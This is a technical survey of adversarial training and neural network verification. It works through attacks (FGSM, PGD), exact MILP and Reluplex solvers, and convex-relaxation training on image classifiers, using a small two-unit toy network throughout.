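# Optimisation methods for maximising neural network robustness during adversarial training

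## Training against the worst allowed input

Adversarial training aims to make a neural network robust, meaning that it keeps its answer when someone changes the input slightly. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the input that increases the network's loss, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. Both the search and the adjustment are optimisation problems, the first over inputs within fixed limits and the second over the weights.

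Researchers in this field first used optimisation methods to check trained networks, applying exact solvers from 2017 on. From 2018, they used related methods that need less computation inside the training loop. Most of the experiments concern image classification, often with the test sets MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

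### Networks, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each possible class, and chooses the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, t). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains it as a switch that turns off and gives zero when its input is negative, and passes a positive input through unchanged. A ReLU network is a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches, so the difficulty in analysing it comes from the switching.

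A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network classifies the input correctly when all nine are positive.

A change counts as "slight" if it alters no input coordinate by more than the perturbation radius ε. The ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within that limit, which forms a box. An adversarial example is an input inside the box that the network misclassifies, although it classifies the original correctly. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, so it has too many corners to check one by one, let alone all the points inside.

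A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show most of what goes wrong. Let the correct class have the constant score 3.5, let the rival's score be the sum of the two units, and let the original input be (0, 0). The margin is then

z(x) = 3.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −ε and ε.

The diagonals of the box divide it into four triangles, each with its own pattern of units on and off. In the right-hand triangle both units are on and their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. In the top triangle only the first unit is on, with value x₁ + x₂, again at most 2ε. In the bottom triangle only the second unit is on, with value x₁ − x₂, which has the same bound. In the left-hand triangle both units are off and the sum is zero. The worst margin in the box is therefore exactly 3.5 − 2ε, and it occurs along the whole right edge, where x₁ = ε. *Adversarial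 Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) works through a slightly larger network of the same kind.

### Three questions about robustness

A fixed network is robust at an input if it keeps its answer everywhere in a box of fixed size around that input. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, write this check as a minimisation that finds the lowest margin in the box for each rival class. The network is robust if every minimum is positive. The toy network passes at ε = 1, where the worst margin is 1.5, and fails at ε = 2, where it is −0.5.

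One can also look for the largest ε at which the answer still holds. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call this the maximum allowable disturbance and define it as the distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified one. For the toy network it is 1.75, the radius at which 3.5 − 2ε reaches zero. Any method that can determine whether the answer holds at a fixed ε can also find this maximum by repeating the check with larger and smaller boxes.

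Both of these leave the weights alone. They belong to verification, the business of proving or refuting a property of a network that already exists. The step beyond verification is to ask which weights make the worst case as good as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this question the form that the field still uses:

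min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and constants, x for an input with correct label y, δ for the perturbation, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and E for the average over the data. L is the training loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. With two classes, it is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, so the input with the lowest margin also has the highest loss. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training, as Mądry and Kolter show in *Adversarial Robustness* by setting the two objectives side by side.

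For a single input, the problem can be solved trivially by setting all the toy network's hidden weights to zero. The network then ignores its input, and the margin is 3.5 everywhere. The network needs its hidden units only when the training set also contains inputs from the rival class. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse in practice. When trained against a strong attack, some of their small networks assigned every image the same class, although they classified accurately after ordinary training. Robust classification required considerably larger networks.

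### How adversarial training arose

The inner maximum is the hard part to compute, because a network's loss has many separate peaks inside the box of allowed inputs. The oldest method is a heuristic search, called an attack, which finds an input with high loss but does not guarantee that it is the worst one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, although work on evading simpler classifiers goes back to at least 2004. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the squared size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a suitable weight, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Szegedy and colleagues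 also trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with some benefit, but the training was impractical because each adversarial image required running a slow general-purpose optimiser.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, brought the cost down to a single extra gradient computation. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, a change of ε in every coordinate can shift the score by εmn, and with thousands of coordinates that is a large shift even when ε is tiny. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

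x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

For a linear two-class model, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives the exact worst-case perturbation. It reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation. For a deep network, FGSM gives only an approximation of the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean loss and FGSM loss, recomputing the adversarial examples as the network changed. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, which shows that the improvement came mostly from the direction of the perturbations and very little from the added variety of inputs.

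Those error rates came from the same attack that the training had used, though, and this turned out to be a serious weakness. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single large step with many small ones, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its nearest edge. The search begins at a random point in the box. Plain adversarial training, the baseline in later work, runs PGD on each batch of inputs and then takes an ordinary training step on the points PGD finds.

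On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a wide network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. The same architecture trained on PGD examples scored 56.1% under FGSM, 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3% on clean images. The FGSM-trained network scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones (90.3%), so it had learned something specific to that attack. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes the mechanism, which Tramèr and colleagues had identified. Training can settle on weights whose gradients point a one-step attack towards easy examples, so the loss is low even though the inner search has failed.

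### When the attack gets stuck

PGD can also fail, as the toy network shows. If the attack starts in the left-hand triangle, which is a quarter of the box, both units are off, so small movements do not change the margin. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero, and the attack never moves the point.

| Random start in | Gradient attack ends at | Margin it finds | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
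| Right triangle (both units on) | Right edge, at the height of the start | 3.5 − 2ε | 3.5 − 2ε |
| Top triangle (first unit on) | Top right corner | 3.5 − 2ε | 3.5 − 2ε |
| Bottom triangle (second unit on) | Bottom right corner | 3.5 − 2ε | 3.5 − 2ε |
| Left triangle (both units off) | Where it started | 3.5 | 3.5 − 2ε |

At ε = 2 the network is not robust, since the input (2, 0) gives a margin of −0.5 and a loss of about 0.97. The stuck attack returns a margin of 3.5 and a loss of about 0.03, so it fails to reveal any harm. FGSM from the original input does no better, because at (0, 0) both units are at the switching point, where common software takes the slope of a ReLU to be zero.

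Restarting from new random points solves this problem in the toy network, where the chance that twenty random starts all land in the dead triangle is about one in a trillion. Restarts help less in larger networks. In a network whose rival score sums twenty copies of this pair of units, each pair with its own two inputs, a random start avoids the dead triangle in every copy with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 315. All other starts understate the damage.

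Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found final losses in a narrow range, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks, but weak evidence about rare peaks that gradients do not lead to, which they acknowledge may exist. The accuracy of their own MNIST network (ε = 0.3) also fell as the attack grew stronger, from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 91.8% with 100 steps and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. Each figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and the results do not show where the decline would stop.

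A failed attack therefore does not prove that the network is robust. Carlini and Wagner had already shown this with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened class probabilities of another network. Existing attacks found no adversarial examples for distilled networks, but Carlini and Wagner built better attacks that did.

### What a training step on an attack does

Even a perfect attack finds the worst perturbation only for the current weights, and that perturbation may change when the weights do. This raises the question of whether the outer minimisation can validly hold the perturbation fixed and take an ordinary gradient step.

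Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, shows that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst allowed input, provided that the loss is smooth in the weights and that input is unique. Adversarial training with ReLU networks and PGD does not fully meet these conditions, because ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply. The case for using this gradient anyway is empirical, since the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

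Training can also stall when several points tie for the worst loss, because a step against one of them may leave the worst-case loss unchanged. Mądry and colleagues conclude in an appendix that a step against any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, which is too strong when there are ties. In the toy network, suppose training changes only the four weights that feed the hidden units, and the attack ends at the top right corner (ε, ε). There the first unit has the value 2ε and the second has the value zero, so the training step shrinks the first unit's weights and leaves the second unit's weights unchanged. At the bottom right corner (ε, −ε) the second unit still has the value 2ε, so the worst margin is still 3.5 − 2ε. Half of all random starts end in one of these two corners, so half of all such steps fail to improve the worst margin.

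The damage is limited over many steps because later attacks will find the other corner. But Latorre and colleagues argued in 2023 that a step against a single adversarial example can make a network less robust, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts. Their method, Danskin's Descent Direction, collects several adversarial examples for the same input and computes the combination of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent for the worst-case loss. In the toy network, an even mix of the gradients at the two corners is enough to shrink both units and raise the worst margin.

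The stuck attack is worse than a tie because both units are off, so the gradient with respect to every hidden weight is zero and the training step doesn't change the units that cause the harm.

### Bounds from below and from above

Whatever point an attack finds, its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, so an attack gives a lower bound. The opposite approach is a relaxation. It replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce on the allowed inputs with a larger set of simpler shape, for instance one bounded by straight lines or plain intervals, and looks for the worst case there. The larger set contains every real output and usually some impossible ones as well, so the result is at least as bad as the truth:

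loss at the attack's point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the relaxation.

A training step on an attack reduces the lower bound in this inequality, but the worst-case loss may stay where it is, as it does at the corners of the toy network. A gradient step on a relaxation reduces the upper bound instead. Once that bound is low enough to imply positive margins, the network is provably robust at that input, even to attacks invented later. However, because the relaxation is loose, part of the loss that the step reduces may come from outputs that no real input produces, and the weights then change to prevent errors that cannot occur.

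A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. It is sound if it never calls a non-robust input robust, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Verifiers based on a relaxation are sound but generally incomplete. When the bound on the margin is negative, the network may not be robust at that input or the bound may be too loose, so the verifier should return what Liu and colleagues label "unknown". Every adversarial example an attack finds is real, but the attack can miss others. Empirical accuracy, the share of test inputs that survive a given attack, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy, the share with a proof, is a lower bound.

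A verifier that is both sound and complete would close the gap, but it can take too long to run. Meng and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing within reasonable time. Early tools sacrificed speed, while later ones mostly sacrificed completeness, since missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius. The hand calculation for the toy network used the crudest complete method, checking every on-off pattern, but its two units had only four patterns. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred units.

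## Exact solvers, 2017 to 2019: robustness measured but not trained

An exact solver can usually avoid checking all 10³⁰ on-off patterns one at a time, which no computer could do. Many patterns cannot occur inside a small box around one image, and a single bound can often eliminate a large group of the others at once. From 2017 on, several groups built complete verifiers on this idea. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, and Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, instead rewrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and passed it to a general-purpose commercial solver. A MILP is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which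 some variables must be whole numbers.

### A ReLU as four linear constraints

Suppose a unit receives the input t and puts out r = max(0, t), and that t stays between l and u everywhere in the box. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on and r = t. If u is zero or less, it is always off and r = 0. Both are linear equations. The difficult case is the unstable unit, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues describe it with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

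r ≥ t

r ≥ 0

r ≤ u · a

r ≤ t − l · (1 − a)

When a = 0, the constraint r ≤ u · a becomes r ≤ 0, which together with r ≥ 0 forces r = 0. The unit is then off, and r ≥ t allows this only when t ≤ 0. When a = 1, the last constraint becomes r ≤ t, which together with r ≥ t forces r = t. The unit is then on, and r ≥ 0 allows this only when t ≥ 0. In each case the remaining constraint has no effect, because t always lies between l and u. The four constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

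The margin problem for one rival class is then:

minimise (score of the correct class) − (score of the rival), subject to

- x⁰ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x⁰ᵢ + ε for every coordinate i of the original input x⁰;
- t = W r′ + b for every layer, where r′ holds the outputs of the layer before, and W and b are the layer's fixed weights and constants;
- r = t for every unit that is always on, r = 0 for every unit that is always off, and the four constraints with their own variable a for every unstable unit.

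Tjeng and colleagues put all the incorrect classes into a single optimisation problem and check whether any input in the perturbation box makes one of them score higher than the correct class.

For the toy network at ε = 1.5, both units receive inputs between −3 and 3, so both are unstable. The program minimises 3.5 − r₁ − r₂ over the box. The upper constraints on the first unit are r₁ ≤ 3a₁ and r₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 3(1 − a₁), and those on the second are r₂ ≤ 3a₂ and r₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 3(1 − a₂).

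### Branch and bound on the toy network

A MILP solver solves such a program by branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. The minimum of this linear program is never above the true minimum, because the relaxation only allows more solutions. Geometrically, the relaxed constraints enclose the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle, a relaxation that the training methods of 2018 also used. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust and the search ends. Otherwise, the solver can run the real network on the input where the linear program reached its minimum. If the margin there is negative, that input is an adversarial example. If the margin is positive, the result is inconclusive, so the solver picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into a case with the unit off and a case with it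 on, and repeats the procedure on both.

In the toy network, adding r ≤ 3a and r ≤ t + 3(1 − a) gives 2r ≤ t + 3 for any a, so a relaxed unit can output up to (t + 3)/2. The two units together can then output up to x₁ + 3, which is at most 4.5, so the linear bound on the margin is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1. At the input (1.5, 0), for example, each unit receives 1.5 and should output 1.5, but the linear program sets a to 0.75, which allows an output of 2.25. The real margin there is +0.5, so the solver has neither a proof nor a counterexample and must split.

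| Case | Linear bound on the margin | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit fixed (the root) | −1 | Splits on the first unit |
| First unit off | +0.5 | Closes the case |
| First unit on | −1 | Splits on the second unit |
| Both units on | +0.5 | Closes the case |
| First unit on, second off | +0.5 | Closes the case |

Fixing the first unit to "on" does not help by itself. At the corner (1.5, 1.5), that unit outputs 3, and the linear program still allows the second unit to output 1.5 when its true output is zero. Fixing the second unit as well gives all three leaves of the search tree (the final cases) a bound of +0.5, which proves robustness. The solver does not split the case where the first unit is off, because one bound covers both states of the second unit.

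Smaller and larger boxes are both easier to solve in this example. At ε = 1, the root bound is +0.5, so the proof needs no split. At ε = 2, the linear program's minimum lies on the right edge, where the actual margin is −0.5, so the solver finds a counterexample at the root.

### Why the bounds decide the running time

Because l and u appear in the constraints, loose values weaken every linear bound. If l were −10 and u were 10 for each unit in the toy network, the root bound at ε = 1.5 would be −8 instead of −1. The case with the first unit off would have a bound of −3 and need a further split, and the solver would visit all four patterns.

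Fischetti and Jo measured this effect on small networks trained on MNIST. They looked for the smallest total change to an image that would make the network classify it as a chosen wrong digit, with that digit's score at least 20% higher than every other score. They ran the solver once with the bounds it computes by default and once with tighter bounds, found by maximising and minimising each unit's input in turn, layer by layer.

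| Hidden units | Solved within 300 s, solver's own bounds | Mean time | Solved within 300 s, tightened bounds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 48 | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 46 | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 54 | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 70 | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

The mean times count each unsolved case as 300 seconds and exclude the time spent tightening bounds, which Fischetti and Jo limited to five minutes per bound. Even with the tighter bounds, two networks, with 104 and 186 hidden units, took an hour or more.

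Tjeng and colleagues solved far larger networks, mainly because they used a smaller box of allowed inputs. Fischetti and Jo let every pixel change freely, so few units can have been stable. Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds separately for each image, using only the inputs within ε of it. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, an average of 121 could still be unstable, and only those needed a variable a.

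Their preparatory step, or presolve, computes these bounds with little computation. It first applies interval arithmetic, which adds up the most extreme values that the previous layer could contribute and ignores whether they can occur together. If the resulting bounds show that a unit is always on or always off, tighter bounds would not help. The presolve solves linear programs only for the remaining units, because these are slower but give tighter bounds. Interval arithmetic is already exact in the first layer, because the input coordinates vary independently. The presolve also drops any rival class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

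Tjeng and colleagues removed these measures one at a time on the 4,804-ReLU network. The complete verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 7.8 seconds without the interval step, to 58 seconds when they computed bounds for all possible images instead of the box, and to 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, as three earlier MILP verifiers had done. With all measures in place, the solver settled over 95% of the images without a split, as it does for the toy network at ε = 1.

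The largest network in the study was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, and at ε = 8/255 the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the test images. However, the network had been trained for provable robustness at this radius, which left only about 1,900 units possibly unstable, and it misclassified 73% of unperturbed images.

### Reluplex and the worst case

A few months earlier, Katz and colleagues had taken a different approach with Reluplex, an algorithm that builds on the simplex method. Simplex solves linear constraints by keeping a trial value for every variable and repairing violations one by one. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate input and output variables, and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function. It repairs a mismatch by changing one of the two values, and splits the ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing the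 same pair five times.

A possible run on the toy network at ε = 2 shows how this can avoid splitting. The algorithm starts with all variables at zero and checks whether r₁ + r₂ can reach 3.5. It first sets r₁ to 3.5. This violates the first ReLU constraint, so it raises that unit's input to 3.5 as well, which requires x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, for instance x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5. The second unit's input is then 0.5 but its output is still zero, so the algorithm raises the output to 0.5. Every constraint now holds, and (2, 1.5) is an adversarial example with margin −0.5.

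Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also checked robustness around five arbitrary inputs. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1. A larger radius makes more units unstable, and each unstable unit may double the number of cases.

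In the same study, the commercial solver Gurobi answered only three of eight simple queries within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight. Tjeng and colleagues later used Gurobi to find the nearest adversarial example, and reported that their method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the factor is approximate, but the reversal suggests that the formulation of the problem mattered at least as much as the choice of solver. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result, so its proofs are not completely certain.

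They also proved the NP-completeness result behind the pessimism about complete verifiers. One half of the proof is easy, since anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. The other half shows that a network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to find values that make at least one entry in every clause true. In the network, each variable becomes an input of 0 or 1, and its negation is 1 − x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

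y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, and some input makes the sum equal n exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT fast as well.

The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs extra units to exclude them. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose fails because x = ½ also satisfies it. Requiring max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) = ½ fixes this, since the left side is the distance between x and ½, which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. However, the theorem concerns networks built to be hard, and it does not predict how long a solver needs for a trained network and a small box.

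### What exact answers revealed about attacks and training

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to test whether adversarial training protects against more than the attack it uses. They trained two versions of an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, one normally and one with PGD, and paired each of ten test images with the nine wrong digits as targets. For each of the 90 pairs, they started from an adversarial example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and ran Reluplex repeatedly to find the smallest possible distortion to within 0.001.

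Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 pairs. In these, the average minimal distortion was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, which is 4.2 times as large. The paper also describes this as a 423% improvement, but that figure is the ratio, not the increase. The distortion found by the attack exceeded the true minimum by 12% on the ordinary network and 11% on the adversarially trained one. If PGD training had only taught the network to resist one attack, as FGSM training had, this gap should have been wider on the adversarially trained network.

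The result is good evidence that adversarial training improved robustness, but weaker evidence of how much. The solver could finish only these 35 of the 90 pairs, and on the ordinary network they had unusually small distortions. Over all 90 pairs, using the smallest distortion found before time ran out, the average rises from 0.061 on the ordinary network to 0.203 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. In 7 of the 35 pairs, the adversarially trained network was less robust than the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average.

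Tjeng and colleagues extended exact verification from a few images to the whole MNIST test set. For each of the 10,000 images, they found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists, which gave exact error rates for several networks. The table compares these with the error rates measured using PGD. Two of the networks were trained adversarially, and the other four were trained on a convex upper bound of the worst-case loss.

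| Training and architecture | ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, two layers of 200 units | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
| PGD, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.10% | between 4.21% and 7.21% | 135.7 s |
| Convex bound, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Convex bound, convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 7.3 s |
| Convex bound, convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
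| Convex bound, convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |

For the first network, PGD missed adversarial examples on 71 images. This error is small enough to support using PGD as a rough measure at this radius. At ε = 0.4, the attack missed them on 976 images, which is too many to ignore. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD fails most often when the nearest adversarial example lies just inside the box. They point out that training a network to have its adversarial examples close to the box's boundary could therefore make it look robust without making it so.

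The two convolutional networks at ε = 0.1 have the same architecture and almost the same error under PGD, but the solver took almost forty times as long to check the adversarially trained one and left 3% of the images undecided. That network had an average of 546 possibly unstable units, against 121 for the other. These figures do not establish which network was more robust. Tjeng and colleagues suggested training networks to have more stable units, and later work did this to make networks easier to check.

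Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, examined a single failure of PGD. The image was a handwritten eight from the MNIST test set, and the network had been trained with interval bounds rather than adversarially. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts with ε = 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver then found an image within the same ε bound that the network classified as a two.

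Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss around the image and saw two likely causes. The harmful inputs occupy only a corner of the box, and an attack with a fixed step size can bounce between the edges without landing there. The gradient also points towards a harmless region over much of the box.

Exact solvers revealed the weaknesses of relaxations as well as attacks. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the largest distortion certified by any of several incomplete verifiers was less than half the true minimum adversarial distortion. If a network was robust up to ε = 0.1, these verifiers could therefore prove robustness only for some ε below 0.05.

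### Why the solver stayed outside the training loop

An exact solver seems well suited to the inner maximisation of adversarial training, because it would never get stuck in the toy network's dead triangle. It could still return only one of the two tied corners, but each step would start from a true worst case.

Training with exact solvers would have required solving too many problems. Making 200 passes through 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, involves 10 million inner problems. These would take 116 days at one second each, or 32 years at 100 seconds each. The mean times for the two adversarially trained MNIST networks were 3.7 and 135.7 seconds, so this range seems realistic even for small networks. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reported in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that the exact solvers they knew took several hours or longer per example,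 with only a few hundred hidden units. They judged that running such a computation in the inner loop of training "is infeasible".

Several computers could split the images in one batch, but they could not process successive batches at the same time, because each step uses the weights from the previous one. With 100 images per batch, the same training run has 100,000 consecutive steps, and each takes as long as its slowest image. If that image takes 100 seconds, the run still lasts 116 days on 100 machines.

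The times measured on finished networks probably also understate how long exact solving would take during training. Reluplex finished on 81 of the 90 pairs for Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network but on only 38 for the ordinary one, and a network near the start of adversarial training is not yet robust either. Tjeng and colleagues' solver could also stop as soon as it had a proof or a counterexample, while training needs the input with the highest loss. With more than two classes, the usual training loss is not linear in the scores, so a MILP would have to work with the separate margins.

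A solver also cannot combine the two levels by treating both the weights and the input as variables. Fischetti and Jo explain that the constraints would then multiply unknown weights by unknown unit outputs, so they would no longer be linear. They also doubted that provably optimal weights would be desirable, since earlier attempts to train networks with MILP solvers had led to overfitting.

Training therefore has to alternate between the two problems, and every weight update changes the coefficients in the inner one. The solver can reuse an old adversarial input as a starting guess, but it has to recompute the bounds l and u, the search tree and any proof, because these were derived for the old weights. Researchers used exact solvers in training only later, for small controllers and with verifiers that run on graphics processors.

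## Training on convex bounds, 2018

A verifier that stops after the first linear program of branch and bound is incomplete, but it avoids the long search that follows. Around 2018, three groups built training methods on bounds of this kind. All three used duality, which gives a valid bound without solving the optimisation problem.

### The triangle relaxation

Take an unstable ReLU with input t between l and u and output r. Two of its MILP constraints, r ≤ u · a and r ≤ t − l · (1 − a), contain the on-off variable a. Multiplying r ≤ u · a by −l and the other constraint by u (both factors are positive) and adding the results makes a cancel. Three constraints remain:

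r ≥ 0

r ≥ t

r ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l)

When a ReLU is unstable, meaning its input can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the smallest convex set containing its graph over that range is the triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used this triangle to rule out cases inside an exact solver. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, made it the basis of a training method. Their linear program minimises the margin over the input box, keeps the linear layers and stable units exact, and replaces each unstable unit with its triangle.

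For the toy network at ε = 1.5, this linear program gave a bound of −1. At a general radius, both units receive inputs between −2ε and 2ε, so the upper side of each triangle is r ≤ (t + 2ε)/2, and adding the two gives

r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The linear program can reach this limit, so its minimum is 3.5 − 3ε, while the true worst margin is 3.5 − 2ε. The relaxation proves the toy network robust up to a radius of about 1.17, but the network is robust up to 1.75.

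### A backward pass in place of a solver

Training would require solving this linear program for every image and every rival class at every step, and the program has a variable for each unit in the network. Wong and Kolter considered this intractable with ordinary solvers, so they used the dual problem instead.

The dual of a linear minimisation is a maximisation over weights on the constraints. Adding up the constraints with any permitted weights gives an inequality that holds at every allowed point, and so a lower bound on the minimum. The best weights give the minimum itself. The toy calculation above was an argument of this kind, since it added the upper sides of the two triangles without searching for the worst point.

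Wong and Kolter showed that a single pass backwards through a slightly modified network produces permitted weights. This "dual network" is almost the same as the backpropagation that computes gradients in ordinary training. It tracks a number ν for each unit, the rate at which the bound on the margin falls as the unit's value rises. The pass starts at the scores, with −1 for the correct class and +1 for the rival, and a linear layer hands ν back through the transpose of its weight matrix. At a ReLU there are four cases:

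- If the unit is always off, ν becomes zero.
- If it is always on, ν stays the same.
- If it is unstable and ν is positive, so that its output lowers the margin, ν is multiplied by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side.
- If it is unstable and ν is negative, ν is multiplied by α, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

The freedom in α exists because r ≥ 0 and r ≥ t together imply r ≥ αt for every such α. Wong and Kolter do not search for the best value. They set α to u/(u − l) as well, which gives each unstable unit a single slope and makes the whole pass linear. The bound on the margin is then

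J = B − ν₀ · x − ε‖ν₀‖₁ + Σ l · max(0, ν).

B is the total contribution of the layers' constants, x is the original input, ν₀ holds the values of ν that arrive at the input, and ‖ν₀‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The final sum runs over the unstable units and uses the values of ν after multiplication by the slope. Since l is negative, this sum is the amount by which the triangles loosen the bound, and it is zero when every unit is stable.

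For the toy network, ν is 1 at both units and the slope is ½, so ½ passes through each. At the input, the contributions sum to ½ + ½ = 1 for x₁ and ½ − ½ = 0 for x₂. The bound is 3.5 − ε · 1 + 2 · (−2ε) · ½ = 3.5 − 3ε, the same as the linear program's value.

The formula needs l and u for every unit. Wong and Kolter compute them one layer at a time with the same backward pass, treating each unit in turn as the output and bounding it from below and above. This step takes the most computation.

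### The robust loss

J is built from multiplications, absolute values and maxima, so standard software can differentiate it with respect to the weights, including the part that runs through l and u. Training then minimises

Σ L(−J(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over the weights, where −J(xᵢ) is a list of pessimistic scores: zero for the correct class and, for each rival, minus the bound on its margin. The usual training loss depends only on differences between scores and grows with each rival's score. The robust loss is therefore never below the worst-case loss.

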